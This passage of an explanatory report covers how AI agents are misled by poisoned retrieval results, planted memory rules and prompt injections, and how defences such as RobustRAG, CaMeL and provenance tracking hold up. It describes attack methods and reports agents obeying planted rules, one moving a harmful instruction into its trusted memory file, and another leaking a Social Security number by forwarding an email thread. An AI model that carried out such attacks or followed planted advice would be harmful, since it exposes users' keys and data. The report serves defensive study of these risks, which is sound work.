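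Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker needs little planted text. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and added five texts to a collection of about 2.7 million. Each text was designed to come up in a search for that question and lead the model to the wrong answer. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, even though the simulated attacker couldn't see the collection or try out the search system or the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported that an attack using only one planted text per question outperformed existing attacks.

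*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG. The system has the model answer the question separately for each text or small group of texts, so a planted text can spoil only the answer from its own group. It then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. Written answers are harder to count because two can agree in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore picks out the keywords in each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare keywords. The model then answers the question again, given the remaining keywords but not the texts.

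Suppose the agent has ten pages about storing keys and needs to know where to put a backup. Eight recommend an encrypted drive, the planted page recommends the shared folder, and one doesn't mention backups. The model outputs "I don't know" for that last page, leaving nine answers. With the default setting for short answers and a set this small, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers to be kept. "Shared folder" appears in only one, so it is discarded.

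Another version combines the texts while the model is writing. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives that word after reading each text separately. A probability can't be greater than 1, so one planted text can add at most 1 to any word's total.

These limits make a guarantee possible. In a majority vote, if the leading answer from the sound texts is ahead by more than the number of planted texts, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. Xiang and colleagues work out similar limits for written answers and count the questions where every answer the attacker could force is still correct. With one planted text among ten, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

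These figures are minimums. When Xiang and colleagues ran actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG answered 51–72% of the short-answer questions correctly. Across all attacks, the model gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–100% without the defence. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as an ordinary system.

The guarantee assumes that sound texts with useful information outnumber the planted ones. It no longer holds when five of the ten texts are planted, and PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question. RobustRAG therefore defends against that attack only if most of the planted texts fail to reach the top ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for web search, because an attacker would struggle to push many pages to the top at once. Doing so may be easier in a forum's own search.

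Trojan knowledge creates a further difficulty, because only texts that address the question count as votes. Nine sound guides might all discuss permissions and replacing keys without mentioning where to put a backup. If only the planted post says where, the attacker's answer wins with the only vote. An attacker can make this more likely by choosing a detail that few people write about.

### Later ways to find the majority

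*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, separates defences that act during the search from those that act while the model writes its answer. RobustRAG acts at the writing stage. Two later methods select or combine the texts before the model writes its final answer.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid losing information as RobustRAG does when it reduces answers to keywords. It also gets a separate answer from each document, but it then uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of the set with higher-ranked search results. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

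This greatly improved longer answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies, a second model scored them at 80.1 out of 100 with the new method and 61.2 with RobustRAG. With an attack in the top search result, the scores fell to 77.9 and 60.4. The attacks in this comparison were planted commands, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends with false facts.

Their mathematical guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction checker is reliable. With two planted documents out of ten, the checker would have to wrongly flag a contradiction between sound answers less than about 6% of the time. The checker they used is wrong on about 9% of ordinary test pairs, though that figure counts every kind of error.

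The checker might also see no contradiction in the post about keys. If it doesn't know who can open the shared folder, "keep a backup in the shared folder" seems compatible with "keep a backup somewhere safe". Shen and colleagues reasonably assume that an attacker who wants to promote a product must produce an answer that differs from the honest ones. But a harmful detail need not conflict with the honest guides if they don't specify that detail.

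*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement in overall meaning. The method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then forms combinations of texts, finds the smallest region that contains more than half of them, and bases the model's input on the combination at the centre. On one set of questions, with 20% of the texts planted, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and the model answered 71% of questions correctly.

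The guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are free of planted texts. Ten texts make 45 pairs. Two planted texts leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. When the guarantee holds, it limits how far the planted texts can move the combined meaning. This is probably weak protection against the tenth recommendation, since moving a backup from one folder to another may hardly change the numbers. A post with nine good recommendations and one bad one is very close in meaning to a sound post.

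### Comparing the post with an official guide

An agent can also compare the post with a single source that it has good reason to trust, such as the official guide from the service that issued the key. If the post is an altered copy of that guide, ordinary software can compare them line by line. Nine recommendations match, and the tenth gives a different place for the backup. The software can find the difference without determining which version is right. The nine good recommendations drop out of the comparison, so they no longer hide the bad one, and the agent has one line to check instead of ten.

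The comparison is harder if the author wrote the post from scratch, because the agent has to match recommendations by meaning and some of them will have no counterpart in the official guide. The agent can't use the guide to verify those recommendations, but a missing counterpart isn't evidence of harm.

A difference isn't proof of harm either, since official guides go out of date, and an attacker can take advantage of this. According to Tan and colleagues, the single-text attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* works by getting the model to treat the correct answer as outdated. An attacker writing the post about keys could likewise claim that the old advice on backups no longer applies. The agent would have to find out whether the official guide had changed, and when.

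Signed and versioned documents make that easier. A publisher signs a document with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since. A version history records who made each change and when. If the tenth line changed last night and the other nine haven't changed in two years, the agent can focus on the tenth. This would be especially useful for skill files, because an agent loads the same file many times. A user could review one version and have the agent refuse any other version until she has reviewed it too.

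A valid signature shows who signed a text, but the text may still be wrong. People also rarely sign forum posts, and a stranger's signature would do little to help the agent decide whether to trust him.

The agent's own notes also have to record where each claim came from, so a developer could have the agent store the author, the date and a link with every note. When the user connects a new service, the note would then show that the agent's rule about backups came from a forum and not from her.

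### What an account's history reveals

A forum post at least comes with an account name, and review sites have long experience of judging accounts. People who write fake reviews make them read like genuine ones, so the wording alone was a poor guide. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) used real Yelp data to compare reviewers' behaviour with the language of their reviews. According to Zendel and colleagues, Mukherjee's team found that behaviour identified the reviews Yelp had filtered out much better than language did.

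That comparison used Yelp's filter to label reviews as suspicious, so the result may partly reflect how the filter works. But later researchers have built on the same idea. Zendel and colleagues describe detectors that link reviews that share a user or product, and others that flag groups of accounts reviewing the same items within a short period.

On a forum, the equivalent might be an account that joined yesterday and has recommended the same backup folder in four threads. An agent that reads one page will see little of this, but the forum has the sign-up times and posting records. Zendel and colleagues suggest that platforms could give agents this evidence.

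How much checking a source's history would help depends on how hard it is to fake a convincing one. Wiz's figures for Moltbook give an average of about 88 accounts per person. Someone with that many accounts can let most of them post harmlessly for months before using one to spread harmful advice.

Judging sources by their history also penalizes honest newcomers. A security engineer who joins a forum to report a serious mistake will have no record there. Schlichtkrull adds that judgments of credibility can carry social bias, citing research in which journalists gave more credit to claims from male sources. These are good reasons to check a claim further when its source has a thin history, rather than reject it. A long history doesn't rule out error either, since a careless author might have ten years of helpful posts.

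### When the trusted author is the attacker

In the xz Utils backdoor of 2024, a contributor's good record misled everyone who relied on it. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and sent in useful work for more than two years. Jia Tan became one of the project's maintainers after other accounts, which now look fake, pressed the original maintainer to accept help.

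In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On some systems, it could have let an attacker run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

The releases would have passed most provenance checks because they came from one of the project's own maintainers, carried a valid signature, and followed two years of good work. That work served the same purpose as the nine good recommendations in the post about keys. A careful comparison of the release packages with the project's public source history might have caught one piece of the malicious code, which was only in the packages. But the two often differ for harmless reasons, so a difference would not have seemed alarming.

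Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to xz Utils. By then the backdoored releases had reached some test versions of Linux, but few of the stable versions that most organisations use.

It is unclear who Jia Tan was, or whether they planned the attack from the beginning. An attacker can also steal a good record much faster than they can build one. Whoever takes over a respected forum account gets its history, and whoever steals a publisher's signing key can sign a harmful guide that passes every signature check. Provenance is still useful after someone reports the harmful change. The version history shows when the change was made, and an agent that stored the author and date with each note can find and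 remove everything it learned from that author.

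## Third view: limit what unverified advice can make an agent do

People who hold the third view assume that an agent will sometimes read the post about keys and believe all ten recommendations. A careful reader can miss the bad line, and checks on the source can also fail, as they did for everyone who relied on Jia Tan. Supporters of this view therefore want safety to come from limits on what the agent can do, whatever it believes. If the software around the agent never lets a key leave its private store, the tenth recommendation can't expose the keys.

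Schmotz and colleagues came to this view after their tests with skill files. They argue that larger models and input filters won't be enough, because the same instruction can be harmless or harmful depending on the agent's task and the information it can access. For example, an agent editing internal documentation can safely share a summary with the team, but doing the same with confidential files would leak information. They call for authorization that takes this context into account.

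The history of SQL injection offers another argument for this view. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers solved this by setting the structure of each command before adding the input, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. The input could then no longer act as a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so they conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model. But the comparison suits planted commands better than bad advice. An agent that follows the tenth recommendation hasn't mistaken data for a command, so a limit has to address where the keys end up.

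### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent has only the permissions that its current task requires. To reorganise the user's keys, it needs to read from their current locations and write to one private store. It doesn't need to write to shared folders or change sharing settings. If the user grants only the permissions it needs, an agent that believes the tenth recommendation will get an error when it tries to write the backup.

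Someone has to write these permissions for every task, and few users would. A system called Progent has a language model turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools, with limits on their use, before the agent uses any of them. Ordinary software then checks each action against the list. Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and email, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

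Those attacks mostly push the agent towards something the user never asked for, whereas the tenth recommendation is close to what she did ask for. Given "sort out how my keys are stored", a model might easily permit copying keys without specifying a destination. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that Progent checks only the details a permission lists. A permission to send money that limits the amount but not the recipient lets the agent pay anyone. Similarly, a permission to copy keys that names no folder would allow the backup.

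Permissions can also be too narrow. Fei and colleagues gave agents two tasks in a row, with no attack. When Progent kept the permissions from the first request, the agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions. When Progent wrote new permissions for each request, the agents completed the second task in 41 of 60.

An attacker can also exploit the step where new permissions are written. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary. Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, can present this summary as a message from the user. In one test, the user had said which account her rent should go to, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. Permissions written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions written from the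 user's own words never allowed it.

Fei and colleagues fix this by giving the permission writer only the user's messages, each with a cryptographic tag that shows it is genuine. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 runs with attacks, no attacker's action succeeded. But this protects only what the user has said. If she leaves the choice of backup location to the agent's research, her messages contain no location to protect. Fei and colleagues prove that tagging her words can't help the system tell a forged document from a genuine one that looks the same. To do that, the system would have to authenticate the document's source.

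### Following data from untrusted sources

Another mechanism tracks where each piece of information came from and keeps untrusted information out of sensitive actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the user asks her agent to find out where people recommend backing up keys and to back hers up there.

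1. A "privileged" model reads her request but no web pages. It writes a short program: search for guides, extract the recommended location, copy the keys to it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the location, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the post but has no tools. The model returns "the shared folder".
3. The software stores that answer with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The keys have a similar record.
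4. Before copying anything, the software runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or refuses the action based on these records. A policy against sending keys to a location taken from a forum would stop the copy.

A command hidden in the post never reaches the privileged model, so it can't add steps to the program. It can only change the answer that comes back, which the policy then checks. A developer could also write a policy that restricts who may read certain data. If only the user and her agent may read the keys, and eleven other people can open the folder, the software would refuse to copy the keys there even if the location came from a trusted guide. That would catch honest mistakes as well as attacks, provided the software knows who can open the folder.

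This protection can make an agent less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a much larger loss of usefulness when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks: turning on its policy checks halved its usefulness. Their own agent, which always tracks where data came from, was about as useful as CaMeL without those checks, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Some of CaMeL's loss of usefulness may therefore come from its particular design.

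Later work supports the basic idea. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker keeps rewriting its injections to get past each defence. The most robust defences were CaMeL and ROPE, which both restrict where the details of an action may come from. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. If some path through the program would send a key to an untrusted location, the check reports that path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. The check sometimes rejects safe programs because it also covers paths that would never occur.

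This design has trouble with advice. If the user says "find a good guide and follow it", the steps are in the guide, which the privileged model can't read. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this a fundamental limitation. Schmotz and colleagues make the same objection for skill files, which people install so that the agent will take new instructions from them. CaMeL would block the tenth recommendation, but it could easily block the nine good ones too. A developer would have to choose in advance which decisions a stranger's advice may determine. For instance, the developer might let the advice determine how often the agent replaces keys, but not where it puts them.

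False statements can also influence a program without adding any steps. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The privileged model has to plan for everything the screen might show, so its programs contain many branches. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to the attacker's site because the program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

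In the keys example, the program might put the backup in a folder if that folder is private, and the post might include a statement that it is. The program should therefore check the folder's sharing settings rather than rely on a model that has read the post.

### Trying the advice on a copy

A developer can also let the agent follow the advice somewhere harmless and look at the result. The software makes a disposable copy of the user's setup, with dummy keys and no connection to the outside world. The agent applies the whole post there. A configuration checker, which is a program that reads settings and reports on a fixed list of security properties, runs before and after. An invented result might look like this:

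| Property | Before | After the nine sound recommendations | After all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keys in program code** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Age of the oldest key** | 14 months | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Who can read the keys** | The user and her agent | The user and her agent | The user, her agent and eleven other people |

Neither the post's wording nor its author's reputation affects this test. The test can also catch recommendations that are harmful only in combination, such as the pair about the team folder and its visitors. But the software has to compare the properties one by one. The full post improves two of the three, so an overall score could rise even though eleven more people can read the keys.

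The copy has to reproduce the settings that matter. If it includes the shared folder but not the list of people who can open it, the folder will look private to the checker. Online services often can't be copied. Some harm also appears only later, so a test that never adds a new key won't reveal that each new key goes to the backup.

Above all, the checker checks only the properties someone thought to list. A list might cover who can read a file now but not who can restore an old version, so an agent that saved the keys in a shared folder and then deleted them would pass. Defenders can reply that the most important properties are few and well known, such as who can read a secret, who can log in and which programs run automatically. This reply is good for keys but weaker for advice about money or medicine, where the harm may not show up in a settings file.

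### Asking the user

The software can also ask the user before it takes a sensitive action. This probably works better if the question describes what the action would do, as in "Copy all your keys to Team Files, which eleven other people can open?" If it only asked "Apply the recommended key settings?", she would have no way to judge the risk. The software should get the number of people from the folder's settings, because an agent that believes the post may describe the backup as safe.

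An approval should also cover only the action she saw. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an approval that works once, for one exact action. If the agent gets approval to use a private drive and the destination changes before it acts, the approval is void.

There is little direct evidence about how well people answer such questions. Louck's tests record when the system would ask, but not whether real users would answer well. Schmotz and colleagues say users rarely examine skills in depth and may lack the expertise to do so. Readers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment missed many of the altered articles, but they were judging text. A question that states the consequence should be easier to answer.

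Frequent approval requests may also make people careless. If a user gets 20 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every 50 days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. This is a reason to ask only about actions that could do serious damage. Approval also does nothing about text she pastes in herself. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally trust whatever the user enters, even if she copied it from an unreliable source.

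### Advice that waits in memory

Memory needs separate treatment because stored advice can take effect weeks later, and refusing to follow it doesn't necessarily remove it. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted harmful rules in the files that his agent uses as memory. One rule required every new program file to include code that reads and displays his private login key, supposedly for a licence audit. The agent did a programming task, then an unrelated one, then another programming task. Each model went through this sequence ten times:

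| Model | Followed the rule, first task | Followed the rule, last task | Rule still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Opus 4.7 always refused but never removed the rule. With another planted rule, which promoted a credit card, it pointed out the problem and typically left the user to delete the rule. That is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't rewrite its owner's files without permission, but the rule remains for the next session, which might use a weaker model. Haiku 4.5 got worse because its first program already contained the harmful code, which made the rule look like normal practice.

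Gadgil and colleagues planted the rules directly. They didn't easily succeed when they tried to get agents to write such rules into memory from outside content, whereas the attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues refined often succeeded. Each result comes from ten trials, so small differences between models mean little. Gadgil and colleagues recommend that important memory files change only after explicit review, and that less trusted files supply facts but never override safety rules. Requiring review can be difficult in practice. Their fictional user, for example, tells the agent never to ask before updating its notes, because he finds the questions annoying.

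Louck proposes that where a memory came from should determine what it can authorise. When the agent saves a note, software outside the model records whether the content came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted source. The agent can read notes from untrusted sources, but can't use them to justify a consequential action such as a payment or a change of settings. A note that the agent writes from untrusted content stays untrusted, even if the agent completely rewords the content.

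If the agent has turned the post about keys into a note, the software will stop it from copying a new key to the shared folder, because the folder's name came from a forum. The copy can go ahead only if the user approves it or two independent trusted sources support that location, and even ten forum posts that agree would not meet that requirement.

In Louck's tests with eight models, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 84% of the time when the planted note was used directly and 68% when the attacker disguised the note's origin, for example by having the agent summarise it. The new system cut both rates to 0% and allowed every legitimate action that had enough support. These zeros follow largely from the rule itself, since the tests assume that the software labels every source correctly. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded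 67% of the time.

The main measured drawback is that the agent asks more questions, because it needs two trusted sources or the user's approval for every consequential action based on untrusted advice. When Louck removed the rule about trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the share of useful tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. It is unclear how often an agent would find two trusted sources for advice about a particular backup folder.

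Others have proposed similar rules. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls it "authority collapse" when an agent's note loses distinctions between sources that would have blocked a later action. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a note inherits the lowest trust level among its sources, and only the owner can raise that level. The system can also withdraw a source, which invalidates every note derived from it. If someone reported the post about keys, the agent could drop the advice even from notes that no longer mention the forum.

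An agent can mistake its own notes for permission even without an attacker. For example, an agent that once saved a key to the wrong folder might later read its log as permission to do so again. In an experiment described in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers wrote an agent's own activity log back into its history. The agent created 171 records of permissions that rested only on its own log entries, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. After three rounds, the share of legitimate actions it carried out was also 14.3 percentage points lower.

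### Harm without a forbidden action

None of these limits applies if the agent only gives advice. It can tell the user that the shared folder is a good place for a backup, and she can copy the keys there herself. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not aim to stop attacks that don't affect the data flow, such as one that makes an agent summarise an email falsely. Louck found that biased answers remained common with every defence tested, including the new one.

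For example, one rule in *Bad Memory* told the agent to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws as part of setting up tests. GPT-5.2 never installed the package in the single-session tests, but in one case it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install it.

Defenders reply that when an agent only gives an answer, a person must still act on it before it does damage, and the software can tell her where the advice came from. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a system that labels each claim in memory separately, so that an agent can use a forum's claim for some purposes without treating it as the user's decision. Withholding whole records instead can reduce legitimate use by up to 40 percentage points, according to research the paper cites. A label helps only if the user pays attention to it, and she may trust her agent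 more than she would trust a stranger on a forum.

A harmful step can also be one the user has allowed. Installing packages is a normal part of a coding agent's work, and in single sessions Opus 4.7 installed the flawed version in nine of ten trials. Banning installations would also stop much of the legitimate work. A list of approved versions would be more precise, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

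The usual answer is to set the strictest limits where mistakes would do the most harm. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a memory should need more authority to justify a riskier action, however harmless the memory sounds. Louck suggests requiring at least three independent sources before an agent changes permissions or credentials, and the user's fresh approval for the most dangerous actions. Most of the protection for keys could come from one rule, that they may never leave a short list of approved stores. This rule would stop the tenth recommendation without anyone having to recognise it as bad advice. It would fail if one of the approved stores were a folder that the user had shared last year and forgotten about.

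## Will stronger models catch it, and will attackers adapt?

The better models become at noticing bad advice, the less an owner needs outside evidence or strict limits. If the next few generations notice unprompted that a shared folder is a bad place for keys, careful reading may be enough. If attackers can find new wording that gets past each new model, limits on the agent's actions become more valuable.

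Models have become much better at resisting planted commands. The evidence about false information is thinner and less encouraging.

### What injection scores measure

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Microsoft Research experiment in which AI agents traded with one another in a simulated market. Planted commands were a serious problem for smaller models such as GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "nearly immune" to them.

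Developers publish similar results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. It gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
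|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 2.0% |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 2.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 5.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 5.9% |
| **Muse Spark** | 16.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 20.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were typical of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in 129. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor released in September, reports that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

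Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, and the same model can resist attacks in one setting but not in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

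These tests contain planted commands. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists the main kinds: attacks by outside experts, a live scheme that rewards people for finding working attacks, and adaptive attacks on coding, computer use and browsing. They all measure how often someone else's instructions divert an agent from its task. The tenth recommendation doesn't divert the agent, so a model could resist every attack in these tests and still write the backup.

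Models that are better at resisting injected commands might also be better at judging advice, since both abilities could improve as models become more capable. One way to test this is to give false information, instead of commands, to models that score well on injection tests.

### The same models with false evidence

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which the researchers had added 770 pages promoting invented brands. None of the added pages contained instructions to the model.

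The researchers wrote three versions of the pages, each with the same false claim and the same number of pages. The first simply asserted the claim. The second, which is closest to the post about keys, embedded it in something like an ordinary buying guide or review. The third backed it with apparent ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists the study among attacks that use coordinated pages to fabricate a consensus.

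The table shows how often agents that saw an invented brand then endorsed it, even weakly. "Warned" means the agent's instructions included a warning about planted content.

| Model | Bare claim | In a guide or review | With apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8, warned** | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
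| **GPT-5.6 Sol, warned** | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| **Kimi K3** | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| **Kimi K3, warned** | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| **Average of the ten** | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| **Average of the ten, warned** | 28.6% | 36.2% | 38.8% |

Planted commands succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of first attempts, while the model endorsed an invented brand in 30% to 52% of these runs. The two tests are too different for the ratio to mean much. An agent in the brand test could meet several planted pages, and calling a product "worth considering" is a much smaller failure than obeying an attacker's command. But a low success rate for planted commands doesn't show that a model resists false information.

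Better presentation helped the attacker only moderately, adding about 8 points on average without the warning and 10 with it. Judging by the percentages, each model's figure appears to be based on about 60 runs, so a ten-point difference between two models could easily be chance. Presentation had a larger effect on whether agents recognised what was wrong. Another model scored their recognition from 0 to 2, and without the warning the average fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims with apparent support.

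The warning also made agents check more. They found new, independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs, up from about 2%. That share was the same for all three versions, so less checking doesn't explain why the better-supported claims succeeded. In 23 warned runs, an agent accepted the false claim and then found independent evidence, and in 17 of those it dropped the brand. The sample is small, but it suggests that the bigger problem is that agents rarely look for such evidence.

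The same study offers some support for the first view. Without a warning, Qwen3.5-397B endorsed invented brands about 62% of the time, while the newer and much smaller Qwen3.8-27B did so about 34% of the time. Reasoning before answering also helped both models that Bi and colleagues tested with and without it. For Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning lowered the rate from 50.3% to 34.2% without the warning and from 43.3% to 23.5% with the warning. Newer models and more reasoning can therefore both improve judgment about evidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, did no better than Qwen3.8-27B.

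The warning also had drawbacks. Agents that received it made 1.8 more searches and page visits per question and used about a quarter more text, and all ten models gave slightly less useful answers.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

After finding Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to commands, the Microsoft team looked for attacks that human testers wouldn't think of. Huang and colleagues used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects, to generate about 30,000 strange negotiating strategies. For example, a buyer might claim that an invented treaty limits the price of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4, so selling for less was a loss.

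When GPT-5.1 played both sides without these strategies, all 1,000 rounds ended in a deal that benefited both. Against a buyer using them, GPT-5.1 took a loss in 0.5% of rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The models handled familiar tactics such as appeals to authority well. Huang and colleagues suspect that training had covered those tactics but not the strange ones.

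This result supports both sides. The larger models resisted almost everything, but their resistance to known tricks didn't fully extend to new ones. The strategies are also very different from Trojan knowledge, since a person would dismiss most of them at once.

A low failure rate is more dangerous when many agents read the same text. In another Microsoft experiment, single malicious messages passed through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes, and even models such as GPT-5 struggled. If 100 agents read the post about keys and each has an independent 2% chance of following the tenth recommendation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Agents running on the same model will tend to succeed or fail together, which raises both the chance that nobody is harmed and the chance that many are harmed at once.

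*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) gives examples of agents that withstood injection but failed in other ways. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. One agent refused every kind of injection they tried, including disguised commands, instructions inside images and fake configuration messages. But an agent that had refused to give out a Social Security number forwarded the whole email thread containing it when asked for the thread instead. After another agent published researchers' names without their consent, one of those researchers rejected each of its attempts to make amends as insufficient, until it had deleted memories, disclosed a file and agreed to leave the server.

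A third case is closer to the problem of checking advice. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, including his account on the chat service Discord. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support. The same method would have reassured them even if the warning had been true.

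The same two agents also showed how sharing experience can help. One noticed that a researcher was making suspicious file requests to both of them and warned the other, which then adopted a stricter policy.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often they do. They also let strangers talk directly to the agents, against OpenClaw's security recommendations.

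Two other studies suggest that false content can do damage without any pressure or clever wording. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a false passage relevant to the question, whatever its rhetorical style, lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points for every model and task. Irrelevant passages mostly made little difference. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to win another's approval. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of conversations that contained a false claim and 27% of those that didn't. Some models lied far more often than others when seeking approval, so the other skills of those models may explain part of the gap. In one test setting the gap was much smaller, at 48% against 44%.

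### Why a fixed attack gives an upper bound

Suppose a checker stops the post about keys 90% of the time. An attacker who knows about the checker can still submit the same post and succeed 10% of the time, or use a rewrite that does better if he finds one. The checker therefore stops his best attack at most 90% of the time, apart from sampling error. A test with a fixed attack gives only an upper limit on the protection against a determined attacker.

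The bound applies to the best attack an attacker can find. Many real attackers won't search for it, and some will do worse than the researchers' fixed attack.

How far the real protection falls below the bound varies a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test with very strong injections, in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, 100 of them would have succeeded

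1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99%

of the time. The lower figure suggests that some targets resist nearly everything the attacker tries. Persistence made him much more successful, but it didn't guarantee success.

Extra safeguards can also work against a persistent attacker. Anthropic gave an automated attacker, again using injections, 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments and let it combine techniques known to work. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

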